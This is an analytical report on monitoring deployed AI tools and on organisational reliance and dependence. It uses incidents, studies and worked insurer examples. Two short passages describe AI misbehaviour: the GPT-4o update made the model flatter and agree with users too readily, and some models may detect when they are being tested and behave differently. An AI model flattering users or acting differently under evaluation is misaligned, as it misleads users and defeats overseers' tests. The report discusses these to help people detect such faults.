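| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | The model's training, which now gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Users, although some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model was slightly off | Released 25 April; OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April |
| Claude models, 2025 | Three faults in the systems that ran the models | Users | First fault 5 August; most fixes between 2 and 16 September |
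| Claude Code, 2026 | The default amount of reasoning, the handling of earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief | Users | First change 4 March; last one reversed 20 April |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Results on OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A deployer that reran ordinary cases with known answers might well have missed the fault too, because it appeared when a user expressed a view.

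The insurer could test for this by running 100 settled claims twice, the second time with a handler's note that argues for the wrong recommendation. If the approved version changes its recommendation on five claims and the new version does so on 30, the update has made the tool easier to sway. The GPT-4o update went to ChatGPT, so a company that used a date-stamped version of the model in its own software should not have received it.

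The Claude faults of 2025 were harder to catch because they were intermittent. One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. Suppose the insurer's tool is normally wrong on 10% of claims and on 50% of those that reach the wrong server. A test on 1,000 claims would have produced about three extra errors in early August, too few to distinguish from chance, and about 64 in the worst hour.

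If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so two insurers could have run the same test on the same day and got different results. Anthropic said its own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A deployer could have caught it with a simple filter on the live output, without knowing the correct answers.

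In the 2026 case, Anthropic had changed the product around the model. It lowered the default amount of reasoning so that Claude Code would respond faster. Later, a fault made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers shorter. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but when Anthropic investigated the complaints with a broader set of tests, one showed a drop of 3%. Companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. A deployer that tested only through that interface would have found nothing wrong while its programmers struggled with Claude Code.

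A drop of that size is also hard to detect. The insurer would need a separate sample of about 1,800 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. It would need fewer if it ran the same claims through both versions. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Mixing a few settled claims into the live queue would help, provided the tool cannot act on them.

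In all three incidents, users' complaints exposed a problem that the supplier's tests had missed. But complaints are also noisy, because people complain even when nothing has changed. Anthropic found early reports in August 2025 hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaints. Handlers' complaints are probably most informative when they arrive soon after a known update, and somebody has to record the dates of both to notice this.

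### When predictions change the outcomes

Once people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes are no longer an independent check on them. Suppose a hospital model finds 100 patients with a warning sign and correctly predicts that 40 of them would die without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of those deaths, so 20 patients die. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would flag the model for overestimating the danger, when fewer patients died because doctors acted on its predictions.

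Retraining the model could then harm patients. The model would learn from the new records that the warning sign carries a 20% risk of death instead of 40%. If the hospital flags only patients whose risk is above 30%, the retrained model would stop flagging patients with this sign, doctors would stop giving them the extra treatment, and their death rate would return to 40%.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this process with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American hospital systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

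- A hospital used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to leave patients unflagged when they are not in danger.
- A hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

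The second result is a particular problem for an organisation with several systems, because the new model had never influenced a doctor but had learned from records that another model's success had altered. These figures come from a simulation, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the findings should lead people to view predictive models as tools that need regular maintenance, not as unreliable.

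Changes in use can also look like changes in the data. In the example above, suppose doctors at first act on half of the warnings, and 30 of the 100 patients die. A year later they act on 90%, and 22 die. The patients and the model are the same, but the recorded relation between the warning sign and death has changed. A statistician would reasonably report concept drift, although the cause was usage drift. At the insurer, people with false claims may withdraw them when they learn of an investigation. The records would then contain fewer proven frauds among the flagged claims, and a version of the tool retrained on those records might flag fewer claims.

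The GPT-4o update involved a different loop between use and design. Users' ratings influenced the training, which produced a more flattering model, and people tend to rate flattery highly. Usage data caused the design drift, and both the ratings and the user trial would have made the new version look like an improvement.

The hospital can address this by recording which patients' care a prediction influenced, and how. Vaid and colleagues recommend this because most ways of correcting for the effect depend on that record. The insurer would need to log whether a handler had seen the recommendation before deciding, and what the handler did next. It could also hide the recommendation on a small random share of low-value claims and compare the results. This would slow the handling of those claims and lead to some additional errors, but the tool would not have influenced their outcomes. Rao and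 colleagues list capturing such feedback loops among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

### What a red or green indicator means

Management often summarises monitoring as a coloured indicator for each system. Suppose a monitor takes 100 monthly readings of a system whose results get worse in 10 of those months. It raises an alarm in seven of those 10 months, but also in 27 of the 90 months when results did not get worse.

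| | Results got worse | Results did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Green | 3 | 63 | 66 |

In this invented example, the chance that results have got worse is 10% before a director looks at the indicator. A red reading raises it to 21%, and a green one lowers it to about 5%. The monitor is worth having, but most red readings are false alarms, and three of the 10 bad months get a green reading. None of the studies above provides rates that an insurer could simply adopt. An organisation can estimate its own rates only by checking results in some green months as well as in the red ones.

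If red means that a data monitor has crossed its threshold, a director knows only that recent claims differ from the reference claims by more than the agreed amount. The cause might be new customers, a new form or a fault in the records, and the tool may still be working well. A failed regression test is closer to harm, because it shows that the tool's answers on known claims have changed or got worse, but the fix may be as small as adding a line to the instructions.

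A green status on a data monitor means that the features chosen for monitoring have not moved far enough to trigger an alarm, given the number of claims. The tool may still have a fault that was present at approval, the right answers may have changed, or results may have become much worse for a small group of customers. A green status on a performance check is better evidence, but Alenezi points out that passing a test based on a sample is a judgement with a margin of error. If handlers re-examine 300 claims and find 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 14%. If the limit is 12%, the check would show green even though the true rate might already be above the limit.

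A director can learn more by asking when somebody last compared the tool's recommendations with the right answers, on how many claims, and for which kinds of customer. If nobody has done so since the last update, or the outcomes are not yet known, the indicator should be grey. Directors could then tell an unchecked system from one that has passed.

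## Does reliance on AI advice grow with time?

The few long-term studies have mixed results on whether people defer to an AI system more as they get used to it. Programmers with more experience of an AI coding tool let it do more without asking them first, while judges in Virginia gave less weight to a risk score as the years passed. Most other research measures reliance only once, so it can show that reliance is high but not that it has grown. Raees and Papangelis describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored.

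### Programmers and coding agents

The largest dataset that points to growing reliance comes from Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

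Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often. People with about 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the tool), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the tool but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful checking. A new user who approves each step individually can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so part of the rise may come from experienced users interrupting where they once would have refused a step. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% occurred because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted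 to supply context or a correction in only about three turns in 100. The study does not report what share of the tool's mistakes users noticed, so it remains unclear whether experienced users noticed more of them or fewer.

The growth in automatic approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, because the study groups sessions by how much experience the account has. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 200 always approve automatically while 800 never do. If 160 of the 200 and 220 of the 800 are still active after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 42%, although nobody has changed a habit. Anthropic also mentions that some people may have always wanted more automation and taken a while to change the default.

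Typical use changed less than the most ambitious use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns have since become somewhat shorter.

In later data from Anthropic, covering about 235,000 people up to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. This figure does not measure how much users defer to the tool. A company can come to need a tool more because its staff use it for more of their work, even if they check each result as carefully as before.

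Together, these figures make it likely that people who keep using a coding agent come to rely on it more. They apply only loosely to an insurer, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a claims handler has to read the file to check an answer. Anthropic expects that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

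### High reliance at a single moment

Staff at Poland's job centres are often cited as an example of people who defer to a computer. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

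Such a low rate strongly suggests that the clerks' review was a formality. But the figure dates from the system's early period, so if the clerks deferred to the program, they probably did so almost from the start. That would be an original fault rather than usage drift. The rate could also understate the clerks' influence, because it would not count a clerk who changed a questionnaire answer to get a different category.

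In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The advice improved their results overall, but experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

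Researchers often express this influence as the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

Suppose a handler thinks a repair will cost £10,000, the tool's estimate is £6,000, and the handler settles on £8,000. The weight given to the advice is 0.5, because the handler has moved halfway towards it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54%.

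The pathology experiment compared work with and without advice, so it did not measure how reliance changes over a year of daily use. The insurer could use the same measure to find out. If the average weight handlers gave the tool's advice rose from 0.3 to 0.7 on comparable claims, their reliance would have grown, though the rise might be justified if the tool had become more accurate.

### The nH Predict litigation

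An American lawsuit concerns the insurer UnitedHealth, whose staff may have deferred to a tool, nH Predict, because their managers told them to. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, and for how long. The plaintiffs, former patients and their heirs, say the company used it to cut off payment for care. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. A company spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company does not use it to decide coverage.

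The strongest evidence of change over time comes from an October 2024 Senate investigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the firm behind it, in 2019. But the denial rate doesn't measure how much staff relied on the tool. The company may have changed its policies at the same time, and staff could have followed the tool just as closely at the start as they did later.

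STAT, a health news site, reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff could still lengthen one stay by shortening another, but they could not lengthen stays overall by more than 1%, even if they thought the tool was generally too strict. A target like this makes employees rely heavily on the tool even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

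Potter (2026) points out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the story behind social media posts about an AI with a "90% error rate" dates from 2023. In their complaint, the plaintiffs base that rate on denials reversed on appeal and also state that very few patients appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

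The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the company developed and used the tool, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. Some of the documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool came into use. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over a late defence about insurance premiums. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and a trial could begin around December 2027.

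### Judges who paid less attention to a score

The best long-run evidence against growing reliance comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, its courts began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

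In a working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the score's influence by comparing defendants just below the cut-off, who got the recommendation, with defendants just above it, who did not. The groups were otherwise very similar, so a gap in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. The chance of imprisonment differed by 6 percentage points and the length of sentence by about 23%. They then repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The gap in sentence length was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and had already shrunk in the next. In most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

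A simpler measure, the share of low-scoring defendants to whom judges gave an alternative sentence, moved the same way. It fell from 45–50% in the earlier years to 35–40% by 2017.

A gap that is indistinguishable from zero may still exist, and the second decline could reflect different defendants or fewer treatment places. The study also follows courts rather than a fixed group of people, and some judges will have retired. But both measures would have to be wrong in the same direction to hide growing reliance. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges paid most attention to the tool while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or that they tried it and did not find it useful.

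Other research on courts is consistent with this but adds little about change over time. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool and called it "useless" and "boring". It attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts are organised, including county customs about the reports judges read before sentencing. Because the tool was new, most of these judges had never started to rely on it.

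Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on decisions. They give particular weight to the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of wrong decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

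The 70% overstates reliance, since judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. If judges who never saw the recommendation would have matched it in 68% of cases, seeing it accounts for only two percentage points. The trial behind the null result could easily have missed a difference smaller than six percentage points. With equal groups, a trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in an outcome that affects 30% of defendants. The trial also did not test whether either group's behaviour changed over the years.

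Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that the Virginia results should calm fears of automation bias in court. This seems fair for courts, but extending the conclusion to newer systems would be risky. Most of the tools they reviewed calculate a score from a few facts, such as age and criminal record. The insurer's language model could give a fluent reason with each recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that explanations have often been found to increase over-reliance.

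### Losing faith after a mistake

People can also abandon a tool quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had volunteers make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. The volunteers could tie their pay to human forecasts or to a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

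This evidence comes from a single sitting, and volunteers can stop using a model more easily than handlers can ignore their employer's software. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This is encouraging for an organisation that wants staff to use a good tool. But it also means that a power to override may increase reliance by making people comfortable with the tool, whether or not they use that power well.

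The effect depends on people seeing the mistake. At the insurer, handlers are more likely to hear about a pointless investigation than about a false claim that the insurer paid, because the customer will complain about the investigation.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Organisations often track reliance by the override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, because software can count rejections automatically. A fall in the rate can mean that the tool has improved or that users check it less, as already explained, but it can also mean that the cases have become easier.

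Suppose, for simplicity, that handlers reject only wrong recommendations. At first they reject 80 of every 1,000 recommendations they receive, and a year later they reject 40, so the rejection rate has halved from 8% to 4%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Rejected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A year later, if the tool has improved | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A year later, if the claims are easier | 50 | 40 | 10 |
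| A year later, if handlers check less | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, the supplier has halved the tool's error rate. In the third, the tool is the same, but the mix of claims has changed. If it gets 12% of complicated claims wrong and 2% of simple ones, the number of mistakes halves when 300 of the claims are complicated instead of the 800 at approval. The improvement will disappear when the complicated claims return. In the last row, customers receive three times as many wrong decisions as at approval, but a manager who looks only at the override rate would see the same 4% in every row.

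The causes can also combine. If a bad update doubled the tool's errors to 200 while handlers became less careful and still caught only 40, the rate would be 4% and 160 wrong decisions would remain. In real work, though, a falling rate can also mean that handlers have improved, if they have stopped rejecting correct advice.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reads this as people giving the tool more freedom and getting better results. That is reasonable, but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and another Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded. Staff might also have grown less careful without either number showing it.

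A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 American judges, in which some judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them and others did worse. Counting overrides would not separate the two groups. The judges who improved on the algorithm were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of whether they would break the terms of their release.

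According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the researcher Ho found that judges disproportionately rejected a sentencing tool's recommendations of probation for low-risk offenders when the defendant was Black. An organisation should therefore look at whom overrides affect as well as how many there are. To learn whether checking has weakened, it also needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch.

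### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 volunteers, along with two similar designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a firm that chose its software by user satisfaction might well reject them.

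In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first seems to make people rely less on AI in general, which helps only if the tool's bad advice does more harm than its good advice prevents.

Handlers who form their own view before seeing the recommendation also have to read the whole file, so the insurer would lose the time the tool was meant to save. It could instead hide the recommendation at first on only a random 5% of claims. With 2,000 claims a week and 20 minutes a file, that would take about 33 hours a week, or roughly one full-time handler, and would give the insurer a regular measure of how far the advice changes handlers' views.

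Another remedy is to plant errors in a system's advice, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did during training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but their checking was still incomplete. A laboratory study this small cannot show how long the effect would last in an office.

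Research on visual search suggests why planted errors might help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for weapons or tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and others later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback improved detection for a while. These experiments involved no AI advice, so they give only a rough idea of how much planted errors would achieve.

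In the earlier example, a handler who checked every recommendation to pay would find a mistake about once every 147 hours. If the insurer planted one wrong recommendation in every 50 files, the handler would come across a mistake about every 15 hours. The insurer would have to intercept every planted error before it reached a customer, and vary the errors enough that handlers did not learn to look only for those.

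The evidence for rotating reviewers is thinner. Rotation is not among the common remedies that Raees and Papangelis list. Experiments on watchkeeping since the 1940s have found that people start to miss more rare signals within about half an hour, which supports short shifts on repetitive checking. Moving a handler from flood claims to theft claims every few months is a different measure. The handler would keep whatever trust in the tool they had built up, and would know less about theft claims.

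Second opinions were also among the remedies that helped in the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Two popular kinds of explanation, those citing similar past cases and those citing the features behind a recommendation, had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. Their table gives only the direction of each effect. The experiments differ so much in tasks and measures that a single average would mean little, and a firm would have to test a remedy on its own staff to learn how well it works there.

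### When reliance seems to rise or fall

The programmers and the judges differed in ways that may explain their opposite results. The programmers had chosen a tool that saved them work, and they could test its output and usually undo a mistake. The Virginia score saved judges little effort, because they still had to hear the case and choose a sentence. Reliance seems more likely to grow when accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish the job.

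The judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. The score counted youth heavily against a defendant. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine. Judges traditionally treat young people more leniently, and they kept doing so whatever the score, because nobody penalised them for it. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that such a tool can change practice unless departing from it carries a real penalty. If the reports are right, the target at UnitedHealth imposed a penalty of that kind.

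Fear of blame can increase reliance on advice even among independent professionals. Virginia introduced a second score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score protected judges from blame, since they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently offended again. On this account, judges followed the advice only when it protected them.

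People also resist bad advice better when they have information that the tool lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had given staff wrong risk scores for some families. The staff had other information about each family, and they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault.

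Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI and other automation. The pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time, but Rosbach and colleagues cite other experiments in which people under pressure relied on automation less. The insurer's handlers are busy, seldom hear about false claims they have paid, and can finish a file fastest by accepting the recommendation, so they will probably come to rely more on "pay" recommendations. Their reliance on "investigate" recommendations could easily fall over the same period, and a single override rate for the whole team could hide both changes by averaging them.

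## Could the organisation manage without the system?

A tool that works perfectly can still create a lot of dependency risk. Claims handlers who accept almost every recommendation to pay may serve customers well as long as the tool is good, but the insurer may meanwhile lose the ability to settle claims any other way.

Greater accuracy may increase this risk. If a tool is wrong on one claim in five, handlers stay in practice by correcting its frequent errors, and few managers would risk cutting the team. If it is wrong on only one claim in 500, handlers rarely have to work out an answer themselves, and spare staff look like an unnecessary cost. Monitors on the inputs, the model and the error rate can show no problem while this happens.

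### Four kinds of dependence

An organisation can depend on a supplier, on a particular version of a model, or on the software connected to it. It can also depend on the system as a whole because its staff no longer practise the work themselves.

| Source of dependence | What could go wrong | Usual warning | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The company fails, raises its prices or cuts the customer off, or the law forbids dealing with it | Anything from none to several months | A second supplier that the organisation has already tried |
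| Model version | The supplier retires the version that the organisation tested and wrote its instructions for | Weeks or months | Saved test cases and a tested replacement |
| Connected software | A cloud host, network or login service stops working | Usually none | A way of working that avoids the same software |
| Staff skills | People can no longer do the work unaided, or have left | None, because the loss is gradual | Regular practice |

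A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. A second supplier, for example, does not help the insurer when the network that carries both services goes down.

### Outages

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface returned errors to many users for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. The models were as accurate as the day before, but many people could not use them.

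On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare attributed the fault to a file that doubled in size after a change to a database. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all of Cloudflare's systems were back to normal after nearly six. A company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, at least through their websites.

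Outages can also show how much people use a system. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to trade, although the finding doesn't establish that they were worse off without it. An organisation can similarly count how much work its staff completed on the days of its own past outages.

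### Retired models and forced exits

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

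Companies that build their own software on a model usually get longer notice. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's published policy was to give them at least 60 days. Even so, the market can change a lot in a year, as Facchini found when repeating the startup experiment. An organisation that loses a version has to retest its instructions and thresholds on the replacement, and its staff have to learn what mistakes the replacement makes.

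Customers can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to its products. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Defense Department and others with similar needs had six months, presumably because the heaviest users could not stop so quickly. A federal judge suspended the order about a month later, but by then some agencies had begun moving to other suppliers.

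Six months is far longer than the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy had in July 2025. Microsoft suspended the company's email and other office services within days of new EU sanctions against Nayara, and restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. An AI supplier could face the same legal pressure.

### Skills that staff no longer practise

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. Hospitals commonly judge quality by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

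In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after, when doctors were using it for other patients. All 19 doctors were experienced. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the software.

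The study was not randomised, and according to the review, changes in the patients, the season or a general trend could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised the question of workload. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original unaided rate. Either the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else lowered both rates.

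A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-tested measure than the adenoma rate.

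| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the period with AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one remains possible. The results for the less experienced group are weaker evidence, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

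Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the finding reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve with ordinary experience, which could hide some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas their own study began after the AI had been withdrawn. The effect may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish figures are the better guide to the first days of an outage, when staff have only just stopped using the system, and the Norwegian figures to the months after a permanent withdrawal. An organisation should not count on its staff working at their old standard as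 soon as the system stops, but it need not assume that they have lost the skill permanently.

Neither study covers people who have never worked without the software. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A claims handler who joined after the tool arrived may have no earlier skill to recover.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Office staff might likewise remember how to complete a form long after they have lost the ability to spot which applications need a second look.

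### Shared suppliers

If many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, one failure can affect them all. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside companies supplied 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most popular model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports these figures and says that large generative models are so expensive to build that firms often have to choose between using an outside one and using none.

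The same firms rated only about 16% of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material, so this was not yet the most dangerous kind of dependence. But the survey is two years old, and firms have adopted a great deal of AI since. Supervisors now sound more worried. European Central Bank research published on 18 November 2026 found that a shared technology can expose firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked firms to prepare for disruption that affects several firms or shared technologies at once.

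A firm's fallback plan is less reliable when many firms depend on the same supplier. If that supplier fails, hundreds of its customers may turn to the same second supplier and the same temporary staff on the same day, so a plan that would work for one firm may not work for all of them.

One firm cannot change the market, but it can find out where its own systems overlap. Suppose it buys five AI products from five companies, and four of them run on the same language model. The purchasing records show five suppliers, but retiring that one model would disrupt four products. The FSB suggests counting how many critical services depend on a single provider or on closely connected ones. To count them, the firm must ask its suppliers who their own suppliers are, and the FSB acknowledges that firms have limited ability to monitor AI companies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk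 Management* (2026) also advises US banks to assess risks across models that share data, assumptions or methods. However, it excludes generative AI, where the FSB finds concentration most prevalent.

A firm depends less on a supplier if it uses a model with published weights, which it can download and run on its own computers, because the supplier cannot withdraw a copy the firm already holds. But the firm then needs people who can run and secure the model, so it depends more on a few of its own engineers.

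### How to measure dependence

Suppose a city council receives 500 applications for housing support each working day, and an AI system reads them and drafts the decisions. Twelve assessors still know how to decide applications by hand, and each can decide about 15 a day. Without the system, they could handle about 180 a day, or 36% of the applications received.

The supplier's repair time understates how long applicants would wait. If d is the number of working days without the system, a the number of applications arriving each day and f the number that staff can decide without it, then

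backlog = d × (a − f).

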